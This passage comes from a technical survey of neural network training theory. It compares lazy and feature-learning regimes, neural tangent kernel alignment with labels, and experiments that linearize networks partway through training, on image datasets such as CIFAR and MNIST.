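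For classification, the regime also depends on when training stops. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) found that deep linear classifiers reach the rich solution from any initial scale if they train for long enough. A network that is in the lazy regime when it first fits its data may therefore leave it with further training.

### Image networks with scaled outputs

After synthetic tasks, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR images. They subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by a factor ranging from 1 to 10 million. As the factor rose, test accuracy fell, then levelled off. To check that the network had become lazy, they counted how many of its ReLU units were active on the same inputs before and after training.

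They then tested wider versions of VGG-11 and of a residual network at the standard scale and at a scale of 10 million, and compared the results with published ones for linear classifiers on fixed features.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
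| Wide residual network, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear classifier on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 points exaggerate the value of feature learning, because the linearized networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding patterns take far too long to learn. They cite a better-conditioned linearized convolutional network that reached 77.4 per cent. The trained networks beat this network and the two fixed-feature methods by roughly 5 to 14 points, but some of that lead may come from data augmentation, which the fixed-feature results did not use.

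Woodworth and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network until it classified all its training images correctly. In a network similar to VGG-11, test error on CIFAR still rose with the size of the initial weights. On MNIST, they trained a network with 5,000 hidden units and chose the best learning rate for each initial weight size. Test error was about 1.4 per cent when the initial weights were at most twice the standard size and about 2.4 per cent when they were at least 50 times as large. Training only the output layer gave 2.7 per cent, so lazy training did little better than leaving the hidden layer random. The standard size was close to the edge of the lazy regime but still gave low test error.

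A smaller experiment also measured the angle between the tangent features before and after training. The networks were trained on ten points on a circle, labelled by a network with three hidden units. With smaller initial weights, the tangent features turned further and the test error could be lower. The angle shows how far the features turned, but not whether they turned toward the signal.

### A map of output scale and width

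The two sets of image experiments leave open what happens when scale and width vary together. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) varied both the width m and the output scale α, with α spanning eleven orders of magnitude. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 pictures of clothes into two groups. The networks used the NTK scaling, so α = 1 corresponds to the NTK limit and α = 1/√m to the mean-field limit.

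The test error and the change in the kernel both depended mainly on the product α√m. When the product was large, the kernel barely changed, and from about 1,000 upward the test error matched that of a network with its kernel frozen at initialization. When the product was about 1, the kernel changed by about as much as its initial size, and it changed more when the product was smaller. An experiment that varies only the width may therefore change the regime by accident.

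Width also has an effect unrelated to features. A single wide network does better than a narrow one mostly because its output depends less on the random start. Geiger and colleagues trained up to 20 copies of each network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The average did about equally well at every width, in both regimes.

*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) adds that a network's weights and outputs have to grow very large as its size approaches the minimum needed to fit the training data. A network near this minimum is always in the rich regime.

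Geiger and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other data and architectures. Every task had 10,000 training images in two groups.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits, letters, clothes, CIFAR | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST digits reduced to ten numbers each | Rich, by a little |
| Convolutional | CIFAR | Rich |
| Convolutional | Clothes | Unclear, with the best results at an intermediate scale |

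The first row seems to conflict with the MNIST result of Woodworth and colleagues, whose fully connected network did better in the rich regime. They used 60,000 images and the ten digit classes, while Geiger and colleagues used 10,000 images and randomly assigned the classes to two groups. The experiments also differ in depth, loss function and optimizer, so it isn't clear which difference matters. An arbitrary grouping of digits may give the network less structure to find, and Geiger and colleagues propose testing more meaningful groups.

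They also found that a kernel method with a trained network's final NTK generalizes about as well as the network. If this holds wherever lazy training generalizes better than feature learning, then in those cases feature learning replaces the random initial kernel with one that generalizes worse, even though the kernel has changed a lot and may well have aligned with the training labels.

A follow-up in 2020 varied the number of training images, n, for a convolutional network on MNIST. The rich network had lower error at every n, and its error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/3) for the lazy one. Ten times as much data therefore divided the rich network's error by about 3.2 and the lazy network's by about 2.2.

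### Why moving features can hurt

In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues compared the feature-learning and lazy regimes in very wide fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. The lazy networks generalized better. They cite *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), an empirical comparison of finite networks with infinite-width kernels, as earlier evidence that feature learning harms such networks on images.

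The proposed explanation is that the rich regime favours sparse solutions, as in the model of Woodworth and colleagues. In a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights or weight decay, the hidden units gather around a limited number of directions, at most on the order of the number of training examples. The output is then a sum of correspondingly few ReLU functions, each with a kink. This suits a target that depends on a few directions, but some smooth functions need units spread continuously over all directions. A network without biases needs such a spread even to represent a constant function on a circle. A lazy network keeps its random, widely spread units and so produces a smoother function.

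Woodworth and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on one-dimensional inputs. A ReLU network with 10,000 units joined its training points by straight lines when the initial weights were small, and by smooth curves resembling cubic splines when they were large.

Petrini and colleagues derived how much the difference matters for random smooth functions on a sphere in d dimensions. If the target is smooth enough, the error falls as n^(−b), with

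b = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for the NTK and b = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for the rich regime.

For d = 5, the exponent is 2.5 in the lazy regime and 1.75 in the rich one, so ten times as many examples reduce the error by factors of about 316 and 56, respectively. The exponents are equal for d = 2 and, if the target is rough, in any dimension. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree with it.

For images, the relevant smooth changes are probably small deformations, which shift pixels without changing what the picture shows. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that pixels moved by one position on average, and compared the resulting change in the output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to deformations. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't vary sensitivity independently of the regime, so it doesn't prove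 that sensitivity caused the extra errors.

The rich networks became less sensitive to pixels at the edges of the images, which matter little for classification. Their features had therefore moved toward the signal in one respect, but they generalized worse than networks whose features had not moved. On this account, the benefit of ignoring irrelevant pixels was smaller than the harm from learning a less smooth function.

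Many of the best convolutional networks are sensitive to deformations at initialization and become less so during training. Petrini and colleagues did not know why learning features makes these networks smoother but makes fully connected ones less smooth.

Theorists have since concentrated on the rich regime. In a 2026 survey of the field, Simon and colleagues write that linearized networks often overestimate how much data a network needs. Linearization can also underestimate it, as it does for the fully connected networks in these image experiments.

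### Answers for a missing region

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino's *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) tests whether networks in the two regimes can generalize to inputs unlike any in the training data. Each input is a pair of angles, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them lies in the upper half of its circle (logical XOR). The network receives the cosine and sine of each angle, but the label depends only on the signs of the sines.

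Brandon and colleagues trained tanh networks with 100 hidden units from initial weights of different sizes, withholding a square patch of angle pairs from the training data. Only the rich networks gave the right answers inside the patch. After training, their first layer no longer depended on the cosines, while the first layer of the lazy networks still mixed all four inputs at random.

Ignoring the cosines helps because the angles θ and 180° − θ have the same sine, so a network that uses only sines must treat them alike. It can then predict outputs in a region missing from the training data by using that region's mirror image. This ties the direction of the features to generalization much more closely than a plot of test error against scale does. One could test whether the direction is the cause by removing the cosine weights from a lazy network and checking whether it then generalizes.

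The evidence concerns the hidden layer, but the tangent features can keep some irrelevant information even when the hidden activations have none. This is because the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights contains the input, including the cosines.

Common similarity measures can also miss the difference between the regimes. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, trained rich and lazy tanh networks to classify points on a two-dimensional surface. When they rotated one network's hidden activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, the two matched almost perfectly. Other standard measures, including one equivalent to the centred alignment between the two hidden-feature kernels, also showed only small differences.

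Their own measure is based on how far the hidden activations move when the input moves a little in each direction. If one network stretches some direction three times as much as the other, and the two match in every other direction, the similarity at that input is 1/3. The regimes were clearly different by this measure. The rich networks stretched the input space near the boundaries between classes, while the lazy ones kept their initial random pattern. Two networks can therefore have almost the same hidden-feature kernel but differ locally in ways that matter for the task.

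### Tanh and ReLU

These experiments change how far a network is from being linear in its parameters, whereas changing the activation function tests the effect of non-linearity in the input. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks in which they controlled how closely the arrangement of the inputs matched that of the labels. The hidden activations of tanh networks tended to reflect the labels, while those of ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' structure. When the labels varied in only a few dimensions, the tanh networks also represented the task's separate factors more distinctly.

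This may be partly because a ReLU unit receives no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive, whereas a tanh unit receives some gradient from every input. Different ReLU units can therefore specialize in different regions of the input space. Alleman and colleagues found that tanh units tend to take on the structure of the labels.

A comparison of hidden activations leaves out the first layer's part of the NTK, which is where Shan and Bordelon found the specialization of ReLU networks. The comparison therefore does not imply that the NTK of a ReLU network aligns less.

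The experiments with angles and surfaces both used tanh, so this result affects how far their findings generalize. Rich ReLU networks might keep more of the irrelevant inputs, such as the cosines. The test with the missing patch is worth repeating with these networks to see whether they still succeed.

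## Measurements of the kernel during ordinary training

Experiments that vary the regime show how feature learning affects test error but reveal little about how the kernel changes during training. To track these changes, researchers train a network as usual, compute its empirical NTK at intervals and compare the kernel's eigenvectors with the labels.

Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, reported one of the first detailed measurements. They trained a six-layer network on 10,000 points sampled from the Mona Lisa to predict each point's brightness from its position. Almost from the start of training, the kernel's top 20 eigenvectors accounted for about 90 per cent of the squared length of the vector of brightness labels, and the top 200 accounted for about 98 per cent. When plotted as images, the leading eigenvectors resembled parts of the painting.

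Some of this alignment may predate training, since the top eigenvectors of an untrained kernel are usually smooth patterns and much of a portrait is smooth. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) argues that similar inputs in natural data tend to have similar labels, so the labels already correlate strongly with the NTK. In a five-layer network trained on all of CIFAR-10, this alignment persisted throughout training.

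### A kernel with fewer strong directions

Baratin and colleagues made the most complete set of such measurements. They began with a task simple enough to plot, classifying points in a square by whether they lie inside a central disk that covers half the square's area. They trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer on 500 points and evaluated its kernel on a grid of 2,500. After some training, the disk's circular boundary appeared in the top eigenfunctions. The twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5 per cent of the largest at the start to 0.2 per cent after 2,000 steps, so the kernel weighted its first eigenfunction more heavily relative to its twentieth than it had before training.

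They then trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network has one output for each of the ten classes, so the kernel matrix for 100 images has 1,000 rows. The matrix for all 50,000 training images would have 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries, so they computed it on batches of 100.

By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the kernel changed in shape as well as size. Baratin and colleagues summarize the change of shape by the effective rank. Let μⱼ be the j-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Then

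effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ μⱼ log μⱼ).

Four equal eigenvalues have an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97 per cent of their sum and the others 1 per cent each, the effective rank is 1.18. In VGG19, the effective rank fell early in training to less than 10 per cent of its initial value, and the largest 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70 per cent of the sum.

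Training and test batches gave very similar eigenvalues, so the choice of images probably matters little for these figures. But a batch of 100 images contains only about ten from each class, too few to reveal patterns specific to rare kinds of image.

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, also found that the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues rises and its effective rank falls during much of training. At the point of lowest test loss, widening a network generally raised the effective rank, while giving a small network more data lowered it, yet both changes reduced the test loss at about the same rate. A low effective rank is therefore not a reliable sign of good generalization. It also does not imply alignment, since a kernel can concentrate on directions unrelated to the labels.

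### Clean and noisy labels

Baratin and colleagues measured the kernel's centred alignment with the labels to see which directions the kernel favours. On held-out images, the alignment rose during training in a fully connected network on MNIST and in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Training did not use the labels of these images, so the rise is direct evidence that the kernel becomes more aligned with the signal, at least for new images from the same source as the training images.

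They also trained VGG19 with some of the training labels replaced by random ones, but kept the test labels clean. While test accuracy was rising, the kernel aligned much more with the clean labels of test images than with the noisy labels of training images. The toy model of Shan and Bordelon, where the kernel gains a multiple of yy', would imply the opposite, because y there includes the noise.

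A kernel that aligns only with the signal would produce such a gap between clean and noisy labels. If half of the labels are random, the centred noisy and clean label vectors have a cosine of about 0.5. A rank-one kernel along the clean labels then has an alignment of 1 with the clean labels and about 0.25 with the noisy ones.

The gap could appear even if training did not steer the kernel toward the signal, because label noise lowers the measured alignment of any kernel that does not depend on the noise, including an untrained kernel that happens to suit natural images. The comparison also changes both the images and the labels. Measuring alignment on the same training images with both the noisy and the original labels would separate these effects. The rise in alignment on test images is better evidence than the gap, because a fixed kernel's alignment would not rise.

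The preference for the signal also weakens later in training. Under heavy label noise, the kernel's effective rank on training images fell while test accuracy improved, then rose again once the network began to overfit. The alignment of individual layers tended to peak when test accuracy did. This pattern would make sense if the kernel spreads out again to fit individual mislabelled images, but these measurements and test accuracy might move together for some other reason.

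In another experiment, Baratin and colleagues mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 difficult examples and measured the alignment separately on equal-sized samples of each. When the difficult examples were digits with random labels, the kernel aligned faster and more strongly with the ordinary digits. The same happened with correctly labeled Japanese characters as the difficult examples, though alignment with the characters rose later in training.

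The Japanese characters' labels also contain signal, but like the randomly labelled digits, these characters are harder to learn and ten times rarer than the ordinary digits. So the kernel may favour whatever is common and easy to learn, which often coincides with the signal because noise has no common pattern.

### Depth and learning rate

Both early studies found stronger alignment in deeper networks. Kopitkov and Indelman also widened two-layer networks and found that this increased alignment only slightly. In Baratin and colleagues' experiments, alignment started to rise later in deeper networks but rose faster. The gap between easy and difficult examples was also larger in deeper networks but closed sooner.

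Kopitkov and Indelman attribute the effect of depth to the greater non-linearity of deeper networks. But depth has the same effect in linear networks, whose output is non-linear only in the parameters, so that kind of non-linearity is enough.

A higher learning rate also strengthens alignment. When Baratin and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank of VGG19's tangent kernel still dropped early in training, but only to a level about three times as high as at 0.01. The equations for very small steps cannot explain this difference, because in them the learning rate affects only the speed of training.

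A finite step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign at each step and grows. In many networks the largest eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and then hovers around that value, which is called the edge of stability. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens to the eigenvectors at this stage. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR images from two classes, starting from the same weights with different learning rates and stopping at roughly the same training loss. The networks trained with higher learning rates ended with more strongly aligned kernels.

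Much of the gain in alignment came while sharpness was falling. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss, and for the squared loss it is nearly proportional to the largest NTK eigenvalue. In one run, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step while sharpness was falling, and changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while sharpness was rising. Adding a sharpness penalty to training with very small steps also raised alignment, which supports the view that falling sharpness is a cause of the gain.

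Baratin and colleagues measured image classifiers from around 2020. Jiang and colleagues report the effect of the learning rate in other architectures too, including transformers. But they measure alignment with the training labels, so a higher learning rate might also strengthen alignment with noise. The test loss did improve after periods in which alignment rose, but this is only a correlation.

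### Why some layers align more than others

The NTK is a sum of kernels, one for each layer's parameters. In VGG19, Baratin and colleagues found that several intermediate layers reached an alignment above 0.5. They had expected alignment to increase toward the output and could not explain why it was relatively low in the last layers.

Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an explanation. In a fully connected network, the gradient with respect to a single weight is the activation entering that weight multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the input of the unit that the weight feeds. The kernel of layer l therefore factorizes:

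K_l(x, x') = [h(x)·h(x')] [g(x)·g(x')].

Here h(x) contains the activations entering the layer, and g(x) contains the gradients backpropagated to it from the output. If either factor is nearly the same for every pair of inputs, the layer's kernel is a poor predictor of the labels.

Both factors deteriorate as they pass through random layers. For a very wide ReLU network with L layers, Lou and colleagues calculate that the forward factor approaches the same value for all pairs of clearly different inputs, with differences that shrink as l^(−2). The backward factor has to travel through the remaining layers, and in the early part of a deep network it shrinks as (l/L)³. An early layer thus has informative activations but uninformative gradients, and a late layer has the reverse. The two are in balance when

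l^(−2) ≈ (l/L)³, which gives l ≈ L^(3/5).

Lou and colleagues conjecture that the balanced layers align most during training. Apart from a constant factor, this predicts that alignment peaks at layer 4 in a network of 10 layers and layer 16 in one of 100. They trained fully connected networks of different depths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the position of the most aligned layer grew with depth at close to the predicted rate.

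The theory describes a network before it is trained on any labels, so it predicts where alignment will be strongest but does not derive the alignment itself. It also does not determine the constant factor, and in practice alignment peaked in different places: in the early layers of the fully connected networks, in the middle of VGG19 and near the end of ResNet18, a residual network. The location of the peak also changed with the learning rate and batch size. Higher peaks tended to go with better generalization, but Lou and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, and the same training settings could have produced both the higher peaks and the better generalization.

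### Shortcuts

We can use held-out labels to distinguish signal from random noise, but not from a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label only because of how someone collected the data. The Waterbirds dataset contains a shortcut by design. In its training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 per cent of the landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well by using the background. This shortcut fails when the background doesn't match the bird.

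Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated how shortcuts enter a linear network's kernel, which they take to be x·x'. Their inputs form clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data, has its centre at μₖ and has a variance of v in every direction. If the centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

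v + πₖ|μₖ|²,

and the size of its weight in the best linear predictor is

πₖ|μₖ| / (v + πₖ|μₖ|²).

Suppose the shortcut works in two clusters that each hold 45 per cent of the data and fails in two that each hold 5 per cent, and that all the cluster centres have length 1.

| Variance v | Eigenvalue, large cluster | Eigenvalue, small cluster | Weight, large cluster | Weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
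| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In both cases the kernel favours the common clusters, so the network learns them first. When the clusters are tight, the gap between the common clusters and the rest mostly closes by the end of training, but when they are widely spread, the final predictor still relies mainly on the shortcut after training has converged.

Lim and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits. On 500 training images, the kernel aligned more with a shortcut label than with the true label, and the network's test predictions also agreed more with the shortcut. However, the researchers had chosen each shortcut label by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was built in. A test on MNIST avoids this problem because they controlled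 the shortcut, placing a small patch in the corner of most digits of one class. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to seven by seven pixels raised the kernel's alignment with it.

Baratin and colleagues had anticipated this risk, suggesting that a preference for a few highly predictive features could make networks brittle when correlations are spurious. The same risk limits what they can conclude from their own test labels. If a shortcut works equally well in the training and test sets, a kernel that follows it will become more aligned with clean, held-out labels.

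### From alignment to generalization

Baratin and colleagues argue that alignment acts as regularization, and they illustrate this with a linear model in which one feature carries the signal and ten weaker features carry only noise. After each gradient step, their algorithm rescales each feature direction in proportion to the error that remains along it. The signal accounts for most of the error at first, so its direction grows while the noise directions shrink until learning along them almost stops. With 50 training examples, the algorithm reached a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent.

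The rule works because the signal is stronger than the noise. If the noise caused the larger errors, the same rule would amplify the noise. Baratin and colleagues' working hypothesis is that non-linear training has a similar effect in real networks. To support it, they multiply the length of each training step by the size of the tangent features at that step, then add up the results. This sum tracked the gap between training and test performance when they varied a network's width or the share of corrupted labels. But this is a correlation, and corrupting labels could affect both quantities without one causing the other.

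A more recent theorem connects the trained tangent features to this gap directly. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, ask how much a network's predictions would change if one noisy training label were replaced by a fresh measurement. The answer depends on an effective dimension. For a model that is linear in its parameters, this is

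D = Σⱼ (λⱼ / (λⱼ + r))²,

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix divided by the number of examples n, and r is the strength of the ridge penalty. An eigenvalue far above r counts as almost one dimension, and one far below r as almost none. For non-linear networks, the formula also includes the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters. The expected gap between test and training loss is then at most

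√(8RDs²/n) + 2Ds²/n,

where R is the expected training loss, D is now the expected effective dimension and s² is the variance of Gaussian label noise. Unlike the bound of Arora and colleagues, this one allows for a kernel that has adapted to its labels, because it takes into account how the labels influence the trained network.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 51,712 parameters, trained on 4,096 examples, the median effective dimension of the kernel fell from 12.6 at initialization to 3.52 after training. These figures use a penalty of r = 0.01, far above the one used in training. With r = 0.0003, the trained kernel's effective dimension was 36.7. On three real datasets (house prices, wine quality and superconductors), an estimate modelled on the bound was about two to six times the observed gap.

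The theorem covers squared loss and requires the trained network to be at a well-behaved local minimum. Its test loss is computed on the same inputs with new noise, so the theorem does not cover new images. A small effective dimension also does not imply alignment with the signal, because a kernel whose only strong direction is irrelevant to the task has one too. A network with such a kernel can have a small gap between training and test loss because it does badly on both.

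## Experiments that freeze the kernel partway through training

Freezing the kernel partway through training tests more directly whether its movement makes the network generalize better, a question that measuring the kernel during training leaves open. The experimenter trains a network normally until time t, linearizes it around its current parameters, and then continues training the linearized network, whose tangent features stay fixed.

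Freezing the kernel at t = 0 means training with the initial kernel. At a later t, the kernel has already adapted to the data, while the architecture and training examples are the same. The comparison between these two cases tests what the kernel has learned by time t.

### What the frozen network inherits

Suppose the linearized network trains on the squared loss until it fits its training data. Its prediction at a new input x is then

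f_t(x) + k_t(x)' K_t⁻¹ (y − f_t),

where K_t is the kernel at the time of the switch and f_t is the network's output at that time. The linearized network therefore inherits both a kernel and a head start, because it begins with everything the network can already predict.

If the kernel has not changed since initialization, the time of the switch makes no difference. Training has then only added a weighted sum of similarities k(x)'v to the output, and the formula gives the same prediction for every v. So if a later switch improves the final result, the kernel must have changed. But the improvement could come from the network's output at the switch, which earlier kernels helped to produce, rather than from K_t itself. To test K_t alone, one can leave out that output and predict with k_t(x)'K_t⁻¹y.

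### A better kernel within a few epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, applied this design to ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They linearized the network after different numbers of epochs, trained each linearized network for 200 more epochs, and recorded its error at the best stopping point.

Linearizing the network after three or four epochs instead of at initialization cut the share of test images it misclassified by a factor of at least 3. Networks linearized after 30 to 90 epochs, 15 to 45 per cent of the way through training, did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

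These linearized networks kept their head start, so the factor of 3 doesn't measure the kernel's effect alone. They also trained at a learning rate of 0.001, while the original network trained at 0.1. To separate the effect of freezing the kernel from the effect of the lower rate, Fort and colleagues trained copies of the network from the same starting points at 0.001 but let their kernels change.

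The copies with moving kernels did better than the linearized networks only when both started from a point in the first few epochs. After that, freezing the kernel did little harm to performance at a low learning rate, and the remaining gap to normal training came from the high learning rate.

A second-order Taylor expansion, which lets the tangent features change linearly with the parameters, gave lower error than the first-order one. Its error still depended on the switch time in much the same way.

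### The trained kernel without the head start

*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) tests the after kernel, which is the NTK of a trained network. Long computed this kernel after 0 to 200 epochs of training and used it in a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin in the kernel's features. This classifier is trained from scratch, so it benefits from the network's training only through the kernel.

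The tasks were to tell threes from eights and fives from sixes on MNIST, and cats from dogs on CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the after kernel had a much lower test error than the initial kernel, and most of the gain came within a few epochs. For the convolutional network on the digits, the initial kernel was already good and improved little.

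For much of training, the classifier that used the after kernel was also more accurate than the network that produced it, though the network caught up later. Long concludes that "the kernel is learned first, and then the network". This is similar to silent alignment, but in networks with a standard initialization.

The stronger alignment that Jiang and colleagues found at higher learning rates may also improve predictions on new data. When Long trained networks to the same training loss at different learning rates, the higher rates generally produced kernels with lower test error.

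The last layer's hidden-feature kernel was usually almost as accurate as the full NTK, even in fully connected networks, where the two kernels had become quite different. But the full NTK was substantially more accurate for the convolutional network on fives and sixes.

Long used the same training images to produce the kernel and to fit the classifier, so it was unclear whether the kernel would also help with new training examples. A later experiment tested this.

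### Tasks on which the initial kernel wins

A network often outperforms its linearization at initialization, and researchers call the difference the non-linear advantage. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that it can be negative. For each task, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images +1 or −1 according to the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's initial NTK. They did this for a small fully connected network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and ResNet18.

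Both the networks and their linearizations were less accurate on held-out images for later eigenfunctions than for the first ones. The initial kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, even for networks whose kernels later changed. But the linearized networks were considerably more accurate than the real ones. The result was the same with the Adam optimizer. With MNIST images, LeNet and its linearization switched order in accuracy at around the 500th eigenfunction.

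The eigenfunction labels favour the initial kernel by design. However, a good match with the initial kernel does not always put the network at a disadvantage. In another set of tasks, the label depended only on the input's position along one direction u. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs, the initial kernel's alignment with such a task is

|E[∂²f/∂θ∂x] u|²,

where the matrix of mixed derivatives records how the output's slope in each input direction depends on each parameter. They used this formula to rank the directions. Convolutional networks learned the directions with high alignment better than those with low alignment, as the kernel predicts. Yet this time the networks clearly outperformed their linearizations.

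### Real labels and more data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created CIFAR2, a task with meaningful labels, by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Some of the networks did much better than their linearizations, but mostly when the training set was large.

The distance the parameters travelled may explain this. With few examples, a network can fit its training data while staying close to initialization, where the linear approximation is accurate. With more examples, it has to move further, so its tangent features can change more. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore miss an advantage that appears on a larger one.

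They also measured what share of the training-label vector's length lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors. For a random vector of 12,000 labels, this share would be about 6 per cent.

| Network | Share before training | Share after training | Test accuracy on CIFAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

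Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the network whose kernel aligned most was also the most accurate. But the comparison covers only three networks, which differ in much besides their kernels. Even ResNet18, whose top kernel eigenvectors captured nearly all of the training labels, misclassified almost one in five test images.

### Rotation along one axis

The top 50 eigenvectors could capture more of the labels because the whole kernel had been rearranged or because it had changed in one direction only. To find out, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel. They then measured the trained kernel's alignment with each of the first 1,000 initial eigenfunctions, using

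α(h) = |E[h(x) ∇f(x; θ)]|².

This is the squared length of the average of the tangent features weighted by the function h. For an eigenfunction of the initial kernel, it initially equals the eigenvalue. Unlike the alignment A, it is not divided by the size of the kernel.

Training lengthened the tangent features, which raised α for all the eigenfunctions. It rose far more for the 500th than for any other, and the rest kept roughly the same proportions relative to one another. The fully connected network behaved the same way. The kernel thus changed mainly by growing stronger along the function the network was trained on, much like the spike in the linear networks and the extra term γyy' in Shan and Bordelon's toy model.

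### A trained kernel that fits faster and generalizes worse

To compare how this rotation affects fitting and generalization, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on labels from the 400th eigenfunction. They compared the network with two linear models that differed mainly in their kernels. The first was the network's linearization at initialization, and the second used the trained network's tangent features but started from zero output.

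The model with the trained kernel reached a low training loss much sooner than the one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and close to the network's. Tests with kernels from earlier points in training showed that most of this drop in accuracy happened within a few epochs. By contrast, Fort and colleagues had found that a few epochs of training on the ordinary CIFAR labels greatly improved the kernel. On CIFAR2, too, the rotation raised the test accuracy of some models.

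A short calculation shows how the same kind of alignment can have opposite effects. Suppose that training adds a spike γg(x)g(x') to the initial kernel K₀, where the function g equals the labels on the training inputs. On those inputs, the kernel matrix becomes

K₀ + γyy',

whatever values g takes elsewhere. The speed of fitting depends only on this matrix, and as in the toy model, it rises even if the labels are random.

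Predictions at a new input also depend on g(x). If h(x) is the prediction of regression with the initial kernel, then regression with the new kernel predicts

(h(x) + γs g(x)) / (1 + γs), with s = y'K₀⁻¹y.

This is a weighted average of the initial kernel's prediction, h(x), and the value of the learned feature, g(x). Suppose a test input has true label +1, with h(x) = 0.6 and γs = 4. If g(x) = 1, the prediction improves to 0.92. If g(x) = −0.5, it falls to −0.28 and the input is misclassified. The kernel's alignment with the training labels and the speed of training are the same in both cases. If g and h are the same function, the prediction stays the same, which is the cancellation found in linear networks.

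The weight on g grows with s, which is large when the labels lie along patterns with small eigenvalues. A spike of a given size therefore affects the predictions more on tasks that are hard for the initial kernel. If g is roughly the function that the network has learned, the formula also explains why the model with the trained kernel was about as inaccurate as the network. On the eigenfunction labels, the initial kernel already generalized better than the network, so replacing h with g made the predictions less accurate. On ordinary image labels, g was usually more accurate than h.

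### The best kernel for labels already seen

Simon (2022), in *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels*, derived the best possible kernel for someone who may choose it after seeing the training labels. Suppose the target function comes from a known probability distribution. The kernel is then

K*(x, x') = E[F(x)F(x') | data],

the average of F(x)F(x') over all target functions F that agree with the training data. Every such function gives the observed labels on the training inputs, so the matrix there is exactly yy'. Between a new input x and the i-th training input, the kernel equals yᵢ times the average value of F(x). Kernel regression then predicts this average, which no other predictor can beat on expected squared error. (The matrix yy' has no inverse if there is more than one example, so the formula uses a generalized inverse.)

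The best kernel is thus perfectly aligned with the training labels. But a kernel built in the same way from a bad guess about new inputs has the same matrix on the training set, and so the same perfect alignment. Simon's result therefore implies that a good adaptive kernel should be strongly aligned, but not that a strongly aligned kernel is good. The result also does not give a practical way to build a kernel, because anyone who could compute K* could use the average prediction directly.

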